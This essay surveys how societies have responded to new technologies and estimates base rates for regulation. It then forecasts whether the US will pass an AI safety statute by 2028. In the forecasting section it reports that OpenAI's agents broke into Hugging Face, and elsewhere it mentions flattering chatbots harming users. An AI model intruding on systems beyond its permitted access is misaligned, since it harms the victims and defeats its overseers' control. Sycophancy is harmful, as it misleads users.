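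Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology*, proposed that officials notice a technology before the public does and that the gap between them is shrinking, a pattern that none of the stage models contains. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued its first reports on nuclear power in 1956, on information technology policy in 1971 and on biotechnology in 1982. Press coverage of the three technologies peaked in 1979, 1984 and 1989 respectively, judging by German newspapers for nuclear power and biotechnology and Italian ones for computers. Bauer estimated that public controversy in Europe began about 20 years after the first innovations in nuclear power, 12 to 15 years after those in information technology and 8 to 10 years after those in biotechnology.

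Later events give the trend mixed support. American concern about AI jumped within a year of ChatGPT's release, as the trend would suggest, but the movement to restrict children's social media took much longer to build. The trend also depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. For information technology alone, Bauer's chronology lists commercial milestones in 1954, 1961, 1965, 1975 and 1981.

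### Why the cases differ

**Sudden, visible harm.** Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott (2009), in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, argue that one incident can undo years of careful regulation. Their examples are Three Mile Island, StarLink maize and the death of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial. Road deaths seem to support their argument, since they came a few at a time and Congress took seventy years to act. But American farmers planted more modified soya the year after StarLink, and no accident prompted the rules on DNA research and reactors. In *After Disaster*, Birkland examines why some earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents change policy and others don't.

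Chernobyl comes close to a natural experiment, because it affected many countries at once. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) counted the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries. Protest surged in Germany and rose more modestly in Switzerland. France had a few more protests but no significant rise in attendance, and nothing changed in the Netherlands. German campaigners were already fighting a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. The Dutch government, with an election coming, quickly postponed its decision on two new power stations, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed.

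Differences in radiation dose complicate the comparison. Over the first year, Germany and Switzerland received higher average doses than France and the Netherlands, and had larger protests. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could assess these differences in the first weeks, and that levels varied widely within countries, reaching 400 times normal in parts of France. Dose also can't explain why crowds gathered at Brokdorf, in a lightly affected part of northern Germany, while the two Dutch power stations stayed quiet. An accident seems to matter most where people are already organised, which a forecaster can at least check in advance.

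**Who raises the alarm.** Rules came quickly for DNA research, where the inventors gave the warning themselves and asked for limits on their own work. Most of them depended on one funder that could enforce those limits. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes a later episode in the same field that went differently. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on heritable edits to human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos. Other researchers had known of the plan and had not stopped it. A warning from insiders therefore does not guarantee restraint when one researcher elsewhere can ignore it.

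The cases differ in whether people can opt in individually. Bauer points out that a country either builds nuclear power stations or doesn't, whereas each person can decide how much to use a computer. Many small choices spread resistance out and may stop it from becoming a movement. This fits the British case well, since shoppers accepted the labelled tomato paste but not the unlabelled soya. It also fits the German case, where the only mass protests over computing that Bauer mentions, in 1983 and 1987, were about a machine-readable identity card and the census, which people could not simply decline.

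American shoppers contradict the idea that people resist technologies they cannot choose to avoid, since they ate modified soya without much complaint even though labels were not compulsory. Social media is harder to explain this way because governments are banning children from opening accounts that nobody has to open. Haidt would answer that a teenager whose friends are all on Instagram has little real choice. That answer saves the explanation, but it makes "choice" something that people can argue about for any technology.

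Bauer also thought that state involvement made nuclear power a direct political issue, while private companies spread computers and biotechnology. But the American government paid for the early internet. According to Vermeer, the National Science Foundation managed the main backbone network until 1995 and deliberately handed control to private organisations.

Encryption is an even clearer exception. Until the 1970s the American government was almost its only user, and for the next two decades the government restricted exports of strong encryption products as munitions. Businesses that needed secure transactions objected, the government lost court cases, and most of the controls were gone within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996. Modified food contradicts the explanation in the opposite way, because private companies developed it and European governments regulated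 it before it reached shops.

Vermeer argues instead that governments can control physical things, such as uranium, much more easily than information. This explains the contrast between reactors and encryption but not the case of cars, which are as physical as uranium and very easy to register.

National politics works best as an explanation when comparing countries. Koopmans and Duyvendak compared the share of electricity that eight countries planned in 1974 to get from nuclear power with the share they got in 1988. Belgium reached 132 per cent of its plan, France 103, Germany 72, the Netherlands 11, and Denmark and Italy zero. Public opinion roughly matched these outcomes by 1987 but not in 1978, when opponents slightly outnumbered supporters in France and supporters slightly outnumbered opponents in Denmark.

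Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people turned against nuclear power where opponents could stop it and came to accept it where they couldn't. If so, opinion followed policy, whereas most stage models assume the reverse. Italy is weak evidence for this, since Chernobyl came between the two polls and the reactors closed after the 1987 referendum. Denmark's prime minister shelved the first plant in 1976 after looking at polls, so opinion and policy probably influenced each other.

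National institutions explain much less about why one country treats some technologies so differently from others. The United States had the same Constitution throughout, yet its lags for nuclear power and cars are at nearly opposite ends of the range. Divisions among political leaders are a better candidate because they change from issue to issue, and they had the strongest link with opponents' success in Kolb's eighteen countries. But a forecaster would have to know beforehand which technologies will divide leaders.

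### How little four cases can establish

A forecaster might want to know how often opposition to a new technology peaks within five years of its first use. Counting only the first wave of opposition, this happened in two of four cases: DNA and the internet, but not cars or nuclear power.

To turn that into a probability, the forecaster needs a starting assumption, such as a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate from never to always as equally likely. The estimate is then the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two, which here is (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 50 per cent. Under the same assumption, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true rate lies between roughly 19 and 81 per cent, so the evidence is compatible with a rate of one technology in five or four in five. Even four successes in four cases would give an estimate of 83 per cent and a 90 per cent interval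 from about 55 to 99 per cent.

Choosing the five-year limit after seeing the dates can make the result look better than it is. The number of technologies that meet the limit ranges from none of the four at one year to all four at thirty.

The arithmetic also treats the technologies as independent samples from the same population. Bauer suspects that the fight over nuclear power shaped later resistance to other technologies, and people now cite the biologists' meeting at Asilomar as a model for AI. If cases influence one another, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

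Hand-picking the cases adds to the uncertainty, because historians mostly write about technologies that people fought over, and a few famous controversies can't show how often a new technology arrives quietly. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than 19 to 81 per cent, and the estimate itself may be too high or too low. Studies of a single technology have the same problem. Kolb complains that almost all earlier comparisons of anti-nuclear movements covered four countries or fewer, nearly always including some of the same four: France, Germany, Sweden and the United States.

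*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics object that AI is digital, has uses throughout the economy and comes largely from private developers. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, for instance as a warning about policies that failed. That is a fair reason to read nuclear history for ideas, but it doesn't help predict when AI rules will arrive. A forecaster who relied on nuclear power alone would expect national rules before the first product, while one who relied on the car alone would expect to wait seventy years for them.

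## How often the predicted outcomes occur across many technologies

A larger sample makes a forecaster less dependent on any one history, as long as its compiler didn't choose the cases for how they turned out. To test a stage model, researchers would ideally draw cases from a list (a sampling frame) of new technologies compiled before anybody knew what would happen to them. Gartner's yearly charts come closest to this. People who study false alarms, disasters and abandoned technologies have mostly had to work backwards from outcomes, which makes their numbers much harder to use.

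### The hype cycle on Gartner's own charts

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capital investor Michael Mullany counted more than 200 technologies on Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 onwards. More than 50 of them appeared in a single year and never again. Of those that stayed longer, about a fifth became obsolete before they had any mainstream success. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, were spotted early and moved through the phases roughly as predicted. Gartner also missed some technologies that became very important, such as the virtualisation software that lets one server do the work of several.

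Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", in a passage quoted by the cryptocurrency critic David Gerard. Mullany argued that the model is popular because people remember the technologies that succeeded, which they use every day, and forget the rest.

Gerard traces the curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before computing departments can use it. Fosdick wanted to help managers tell promising technologies from doomed ones, and did not assume that a technology would recover after its peak. Gartner added that assumption later in its own version.

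The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work by collecting Gartner's placements of dozens of technologies and adding new calculations. It found that "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies went from innovation to excitement, then to despondency and finally to widespread use. It estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough did not rise again.

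The two figures together imply how many technologies have a trough at all. Suppose that both describe the same 100 technologies, and that every technology which climbs out of the trough goes on to widespread use. Then the 20 that complete the cycle are the 40 per cent of trough entrants that recover:

entrants × 0.4 = 20, so entrants = 20 / 0.4 = 50

Of 100 technologies, 50 enter the trough. Of those, 20 recover and 30 stay down. The other 50 never dip. Some of them succeed, such as cloud computing, solar power and social media, which The Economist names as technologies that spread without a bust. Others may have faded before they attracted enough excitement for disappointment to follow.

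These numbers are uncertain because the inputs are rough. If five more technologies had recovered from the trough without reaching widespread use, there would be 25 recoveries and about 63 technologies that entered the trough. If the completion rate were anywhere from 15 to 25 per cent, and the recovery rate from 30 to 50 per cent, the number that entered could be as low as 30 or as high as 83. The four-in-ten recovery rate is still the more useful figure for anyone watching a technology in trouble. People who own a failing product like to cite the hype cycle as proof that it will recover, but on this evidence most technologies that enter the trough don't.

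Some of the six in ten may recover given more time. A technology that entered the trough in 2021 had three years to recover before the journalists counted it. AI shows how long a recovery can take. Enthusiasm in the 1960s, when the chatbot ELIZA impressed people, gave way to slumps in the 1970s and 1990s, and research interest was falling as late as 2020. Anyone counting during one of those slumps would have put AI among the failures.

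Analyses can classify the same technology differently. Mullany put cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that followed the curve. The Economist describes cloud computing as rising in nearly a straight line, and lists home 3D printers among the hopes that collapsed and haven't returned. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the magazine that little can be said for certain with "vibe-based data".

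According to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja found that most of 151 emerging technologies passed through all five stages before they won widespread acceptance. That is hard to reconcile with a share of one fifth. The share depends heavily on how loosely a researcher reads the "general structure" of the cycle and on whether the researcher counts technologies that leave the charts. Gartner removes many technologies long before the plateau, so leaving them out raises the share that follows the cycle.

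Dedehayir and Steinert found inconsistencies in Gartner's databases. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies spread, without expecting every technology to have all three.

Research outside Gartner's data also finds a common pattern with many exceptions. *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024) looks at new connections between technologies over about a century. In this kind of model, surprise measures how far a development changes what people expected, and suspense measures how much their expectations could still change. The typical order is a peak of surprise, then of suspense, then of popularity. About 45 per cent of new connections followed this order, and 24 per cent fitted no clear pattern. The remaining connections, roughly 31 per cent, had some other recognisable order, such as popularity first, which was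 common among older, foundational technologies. The study describes the typical order as the path of most technologies, but by its own figures slightly more than half of the connections did not follow it.

### Attention and protest

Peters and Hogwood ran the only test of Downs's model of comparable size, counting 2,071 changes in federal agencies. Besides looking for peaks in government activity, they checked whether it peaked when public concern did. To measure concern, they used 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and averaged the answers by decade for twelve policy areas. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven areas, a decade later in four, and earlier only in social welfare.

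If the peaks were unrelated and each of the five decades were equally likely, they would fall in the same decade in two or three of the twelve areas, and seven or more matches would occur by chance about once in 250 tries. The link is therefore probably real, but it doesn't prove that opinion drives government, because wars and energy crises raise public concern and lead governments to create agencies at the same time. The match for defence in the 1940s also rests partly on inference, since during the war Gallup usually asked for the most important problem other than winning it. If only new agencies count, the same-decade matches fall from seven to five.

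Their finding that activity was on average 66 per cent higher after a peak supports Downs, but it has other weak points besides transportation. The average covers five policy areas, including education, which their own table shows was busiest in the last period, so there is no later period to measure. They left out housing, although it peaked in the 1940s. The next table recalculates the rates from their counts, allowing for the unequal lengths of the periods.

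| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes a year before the peak decade | Changes a year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity was higher after the peak in three areas and lower in two. The comparison is slightly biased against Downs's prediction, because for the areas that peaked in the 1940s the only earlier data come from the New Deal, when the federal government was unusually active. But much of the average increase comes from defence, where the Cold War is a better explanation than any cycle of attention.

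In a 1980 article in *Social Studies of Science*, the sociologists Peter Leahy and Allan Mazur compared American protest movements, including those against nuclear power, fluoridated drinking water and legal abortion. They found that protest, press coverage and public opposition tended to rise and fall together. In their explanation, a wider national worry, such as concern for the environment, brings activists money and recruits. The activists protest more, journalists write about them, and the extra coverage turns part of the public against the technology. When the wider worry passes, protest, coverage and opposition all decline.

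*The Anti-Abortion Movement* (1975), a dissertation that Mazur supervised at Syracuse University, had already tested a theory of how movements rise and fall on a movement that was not a response to new technology. If the same pattern appears there, it is a feature of protest in general. In that case, forecasters should consider what other causes are occupying activists as well as the technology itself. For example, *Controversy and Politics* argues that the movement against nuclear power attracted many people after 1976 because there were few other liberal movements to join.

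The same account cites Mazur's finding that people who have taken a side in such a dispute rarely change it, and that few supporters of nuclear power stopped supporting it even after Three Mile Island. Yet approval in the CBS polls fell by 23 points between 1977 and April 1979. Both can be true if the people who changed their answers had no firm view, which would also explain why support recovered a little within months.

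Leahy and Mazur examined only a few movements, all of which had grown large enough to study. Their work is good evidence that protest, coverage and opposition move together in a big controversy, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how many new technologies will have one.

### How many warnings prove false

The tech panic cycle is an accurate model only if most fears prove exaggerated. Checking this would take a list of warnings made at the time, with a record of how each turned out. Nobody seems to have compiled such a record, and the best-known collections each cover only one kind of outcome.

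The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) contains fourteen case studies, including asbestos, benzene and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In most of them, governments were slow to act on a sound warning. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last type still in use in 1999. A second volume in 2013 added more cases, including leaded petrol. American doctors objected to it when it went on sale in the 1920s, and the United States finished phasing it out for road vehicles in 1996.

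The 2013 volume also has a chapter on the opposite mistake, by the environmental scientist Steffen Foss Hansen and the public health researcher Joel Tickner. They defined a regulatory false positive as a precautionary government regulation that later turned out to be unnecessary. Hansen, Tickner and a colleague had searched the scientific and policy literature and interviewed experts on regulation, and found 88 alleged examples. On inspection, most were real risks, risks that scientists were still arguing about, alarms that no government had acted on, or cases where reducing one danger increased another.

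Four survived:

- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a paralysing illness.
- **Saccharin.** Congress required warning labels on the sweetener in 1977, after it caused bladder tumours in rats, and dropped them in 2000.
- **Food irradiation.** Governments restricted it as a danger to consumers.
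- **Southern corn leaf blight.** This is a fungal disease of maize.

Hansen and Tickner tested 88 accusations of needless regulation, many of them made by people who opposed regulation on principle, and found that four (4.5 per cent) stood up. This is not the rate at which warnings prove false. Their definition also excludes fears that led to no rule, so the most common kind of tech panic, in which people worry for some years and the government does nothing, can't appear among the four. Two of the four concern diseases and involve no new technology.

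Putting unsettled risks in their own category further biases the count toward confirmed harms. Scientists can often confirm that something is harmful but can rarely show that it does no harm at all, so a false alarm may stay unsettled for decades while a true one is confirmed.

Hansen and Tickner reasonably reply to some of this that critics of regulation had every reason to put forward their best examples, and only four held up. That is fairly strong evidence that clear-cut, costly over-regulation happens less often than critics say, but much weaker evidence about how often the public worries needlessly.

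Invented numbers can illustrate the selection effect. Suppose that experts and campaigners issue 100 warnings about new technologies, and 30 prove right. An author writing about panics can collect ten fears from the other 70, and every fear on the list will look foolish. An author writing about ignored warnings can collect fourteen from the 30, and every official will look negligent. Both could have written the same lists if 60 of the warnings had proved right. Grady and Castro's cases omit asbestos and leaded petrol, and the European Environment Agency's first volume omits photography and the phonograph. Combining the two lists doesn't show how often warnings prove right, because the share of correct warnings depends on how many cases each author had time to write up.

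### How often disasters lead to laws

Lists of warning shots have a similar fault. Thalidomide and the Titanic are famous partly because new rules followed them. Starting with safety laws and looking for earlier disasters gives the share of laws that followed a disaster. Forecasters need the share of disasters that were followed by a law, which is probably smaller.

Thomas Birkland avoided this problem by defining the events without reference to their results. In *After Disaster*, a "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or suggests that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. The definition doesn't require a change in the law, so researchers can also count events that led to none.

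Birkland studied news coverage and congressional testimony after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Laws followed most readily where advocates already had proposals prepared. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers who wanted particular policies, while hurricanes had hardly any such advocates in Congress. After nuclear accidents, organised opponents and an organised industry tended to block each other.

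The larger of two American oil spills led to less legislation. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 260,000 barrels off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, so it had draft laws to work from, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act within seventeen months. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and released, by the government's estimate, 4.9 million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico, about nineteen times as much. The Interior Department broke up its offshore regulator and tightened its drilling rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill that July, but the Senate never voted on it, and Congress enacted no comparable safety law.

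*Policy Shock* (2017), a collection edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several countries. Some governments rewrote their rules, some reorganised their regulators and some did little. The contributors attribute these differences to institutions, interest groups and how people interpreted each crisis. Because the cases are famous crises, a tally of them would overstate how often a typical accident changes the law.

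The table comparing the older cases with generative AI allows a rough check that starts from laws and looks back for disasters. Six of its seven columns have a national statute on the main hazard, but serious harm from the technology clearly came first in only one, the American car. A law can plainly pass without a disaster, but none of this work gives a trustworthy figure for how often a disaster is enough to produce one.

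### Technologies held back

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists cases in which somebody seemed to have a strong reason to develop a technology and did not. AI Impacts researchers have investigated three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The list also has eleven plausible cases that they have not investigated, including airships, human genetic engineering and, in some countries, fracking.

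This form of geoengineering would cool the earth by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of that cost. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. The number of papers on it then grew more than twentyfold in two years, though opposition to outdoor experiments has lasted longer. One prominent person partly ended a norm that had held for decades, which would have been hard to forecast from any general rate.

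Trials that deliberately infect volunteers are rare, but AI Impacts counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. Researchers ran the first one for covid-19 only after several vaccines had won approval by the usual route. AI Impacts thinks earlier trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month, and attributes the delay mainly to ethical rules enforced by review boards.

AI Impacts itself raises the main objection. The benefits to society may run to trillions of dollars, but it's not clear that any company or government could have collected them. Pfizer would have sold about as many doses either way. An individual actor's potential gain may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and an actor with little to gain doesn't need social pressure to hold back. American nuclear power is also a doubtful example because reactor orders collapsed before most of the public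 turned against reactors.

A researcher who had taken part in AI protests tried to estimate how much protest contributed to decisions of this kind. The estimates are percentage-point increases in the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate targets, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering test | 30 to 60 |
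| Europe's halt on approving modified crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards arms control, 1980s | 20 to 40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering test | 10 to 30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011 to 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| National bans on ozone-damaging chemicals, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden's decision against nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1 to 15 |

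The SCoPEx estimate is the easiest to explain. In early 2021 Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, wrote an open letter opposing a planned test flight in Sweden. The project's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later, and it never took place.

Readers soon found a flaw in how the researcher had calculated the influence of protest, which was to subtract from 100 per cent the chance that the outcome would have happened without protests. This formula assumes that protest made the outcome certain. If a decision had a 40 per cent chance without protest and a 70 per cent chance with it, protest added 30 percentage points, but the formula would give 60. The researcher accepted the point and redefined the estimates as the difference between the two probabilities. The estimates are still one person's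 judgements, made after two to five hours on each case, and the researcher described them as uncertain.

Other readers argued about the choice of cases. One doubted that, in any of them, companies had been ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The researcher answered that Germany's 2010 decision to extend the lives of its reactors had been worth about €73 billion to energy companies, but was reversed after the Fukushima accident. Another reader suggested that successful protests are easy to overlook, because once a technology has gone it seems to have been doomed anyway. The researcher's decision to begin with cases of restraint creates the opposite bias, because it hides protests that failed. The French movement against nuclear power would have been a useful addition, since it was large but failed to stop the national programme.

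Protest can also follow a decision that it appears to have caused. Researchers who studied American nuclear plants from 1960 to 1995 found that protest increased after a company cancelled a planned reactor, because success encouraged the activists. When a company decided to complete a reactor, activists turned to other issues. A historian who compared only the amount of protest with the number of cancelled reactors would see a strong link even if the protests had changed no decisions.

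Kolb's study of nuclear power before Chernobyl has a better sample, because it includes eighteen rich democracies whether or not opponents succeeded there. Five of them (28 per cent) gave up every planned reactor. That rate is usable, but it covers only one technology.

### The rates that hold up

A forecaster could defend each figure in the table if the case being forecast belongs to the reference class listed beside it. The table omits the share of warnings that prove false, the share of disasters that lead to a law, and the share of technologies that societies hold back, because there is no sound sample for any of them.

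| Outcome | Base rate | Reference class | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the whole hype cycle | About 1 in 5 | Technologies on Gartner's charts | A rough estimate from placements that Gartner's analysts chose |
| Recovers after entering the trough | About 4 in 10 | Technologies that Gartner placed in the trough | Recent entrants have had little time to recover |
| Government activity peaks in the same decade as public concern, or the next | 11 in 12 | US federal policy areas, 1933 to 1982 | Covers policy areas, few of them about a technology, and measures only by decade |
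| Government activity is higher after its peak than before | 3 in 5 | US federal policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s | Five cases, one of them driven by the Cold War |
| An alleged case of needless regulation proves genuine | 4 in 88 | Cases that critics or experts had put forward | Leaves out fears that led to no regulation |
| A country drops all its planned reactors | 5 in 18 | Rich democracies before Chernobyl | One technology, and the count includes reactors dropped for lack of demand |

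## Can the record help to forecast when AI will be governed?

To use a base rate to forecast AI, someone must first decide which past cases AI resembles. Reference-class forecasting makes that decision explicit. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, because people who plan a project tend to study only the plan and expect it to go better than similar projects have gone. For example, American nuclear reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their estimates. Applying that ratio to the Vogtle plant's original estimate of about $14 billion gives about $42 billion. The plant cost more than $30 billion, so this forecast was too high but closer than the original estimate.

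A forecaster begins with a question that will have a clear answer by a fixed date, then chooses a class of past cases, finds how often the outcome occurred in it, and adjusts that rate for whatever is unusual about the new case. Once the answer is known, the forecaster scores the forecast. Most people who argue from history about AI don't set a dated question or score their forecasts.

The usual score is the one that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives three bills an 80, 30 and 10 per cent chance of becoming law, and that the first and third pass:

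(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.94

The average is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. One confident mistake is the main reason, since squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight.

Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first part depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. However, one forecast of one law can't show whether a forecaster does better than repeating the base rate. That takes a series of questions on several countries and deadlines.

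### A warning shot and a two-year deadline

One forecasting question is whether the United States will enact, by 22 July 2028, a federal statute that puts binding safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. The deadline falls two years after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The question would make no sense for the European Union, which already has such a law.

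One possible approach is to ignore the break-in and use years as the reference class. The United States had cars for about 70 years before Congress passed a safety law, and the web for three years before the indecency law of 1996. It has had recombinant DNA for 53 years, and generative AI for four years since ChatGPT, without passing a statute on the main hazard of either. Nuclear power adds no years because the law came first. The total is two statutes in a combined 130 years. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of a statute is (2 + 1)/(130 + 2), or 2.3 per cent a year.

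To turn a yearly rate p into a probability over n years, the forecaster works out the chance that nothing happens in any of them and subtracts it from one:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This gives a chance of 1 − 0.977², or about 4 per cent, over two years and about 21 per cent over ten. The formula assumes that the chance is the same every year, which can be very wrong. For example, a federal law on cars was much more likely in 1966, after a year of hearings, than in 1930.

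A second reference class is Congress's record on generative AI, which includes no such statute in four years. The same method gives a probability of one in six per year and 31 per cent over two years. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the prior, under which a law every year is as plausible as no law ever.

Other classes start from events. One consists of five American accidents and scandals: Three Mile Island, the Exxon Valdez spill, StarLink maize, Deepwater Horizon and Cambridge Analytica. Only the Exxon Valdez spill led within two years to a statute mainly about the hazard. Three Mile Island also counts if the forecaster accepts a 1980 budget law that also required emergency planning for reactors. The last class consists of disasters that people remember partly for the laws that followed, such as thalidomide in the United States, the Exxon Valdez spill and Fukushima in Japan.

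| Reference class | Statutes | Probability within two years |
|---|---|---|
| American years without a statute, four technologies | 2 in 130 years | 4 per cent |
| Congress since ChatGPT | 0 in 4 years | 31 per cent |
| Five American accidents and scandals | 1 in 5 events | 29 per cent |
| The same, counting the budget law of 1980 | 2 in 5 events | 43 per cent |
| Disasters famous for the laws that followed | 3 in 3 events | 80 per cent |

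The estimates therefore range from 4 to 80 per cent before taking any facts about AI into account. The last row is the least trustworthy because it leaves out disasters that did not lead to regulation. Even after thalidomide, Congress tightened drug testing within a year of the drug's withdrawal in Germany, but Britain's Parliament did not do so until 1968. The third row matches the question most closely, but it uses only five hand-picked events, so its 90 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 58 per cent.

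A forecaster who starts from 29 per cent should first allow for the time that has passed. By early December 2026, more than four months of the two-year period had gone by without a law. If the chance was spread evenly over the period, those months accounted for about 5 of the 29 points, and the chance of a law in the remaining time is now about 25 per cent.

The next step is to adjust the estimate for the features of the case. The agents injured nobody, and President Trump, who opposes robust regulation, can veto a bill throughout the period. Both facts lower the estimate. The draft bills already in Congress and the chance of another incident before the deadline raise it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. That should raise the estimate only a little, because people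 may support a measure in principle but not vote for it, as in Cincinnati, where the proposal for speed governors had three times as many signatures as votes.

About 20 per cent is a defensible answer. It would score 0.04 if no law passes and 0.64 if one does. Lowering the estimate from 25 to 20 per cent is a matter of judgement, and a forecaster who expected more break-ins could reasonably raise it to 35 per cent instead.

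The wording of the question affects the forecast more than any of these factors. In June 2026, weeks before the break-in became public, the Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A question about "binding federal restrictions" on leading models, rather than a statute, would already have resolved yes.

### What people have concluded from history

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules for AI. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and others wanted the openness of the early internet. The table gives Vermeer's judgements on the features that matter most for governance.

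| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "no" for military uses of genetic engineering looks odd beside the Soviet weapons programme, though Vermeer says it describes policy at the time of Asilomar. Vermeer matches different kinds of AI to different columns. AI that could do broad harm, costs a great deal to build and depends on equipment governments can monitor may suit an international system like the nuclear one. Low-risk AI may suit the internet's looser rules, and AI that is both dangerous and widely accessible may suit something like the rules for genetic engineering. Vermeer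 warns against relying on control of software or of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who has them can use to run a copy. The American government tried to restrict encryption software and failed.

Comparing AI with an earlier technology is useful for deciding what form rules might take, but not for forecasting when they will come, because a technology that is a good guide to the form of rules may be a poor guide to their timing. For example, Congress regulated nuclear energy early because of a war, and the cost of building a reactor had little to do with it.

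Researchers also keep changing which part of nuclear history they compare with AI. Hatz found that the early works on AI and nuclear technology mostly studied the 1940s, when scientists wondered whether anyone could control the bomb at all. Later works turned to treaties and inspections, and a newer group draws on the safety regulation of reactors. Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it. A forecaster who relies on one stage of nuclear history is guessing that AI is at a similar stage, and stage models have the same difficulty.

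Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, use history more broadly, arguing in a 2025 essay that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. They say that AI has not been used to manipulate elections on the scale many people feared, while hardly anyone foresaw the harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users. They therefore decline to say what society will look like in a given year. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and advises governments to improve resilience, meaning the ability to cope with harms that nobody predicted.

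In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, since a gradual start is compatible with almost any reference class. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, makes the narrower point that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. A forecaster should make the same distinction, because Congress could pass several such laws without addressing loss of control.

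Two other arguments from history concern the public, and they reach opposite conclusions. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* begins with Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe who asked the Doge in the 1470s to act against printing, and was ignored. Its next example is the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital crime. There were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, in an industry that employed up to a million people. The article's explanation is that far more people stood to gain from cheap cloth and books than to lose their trades.

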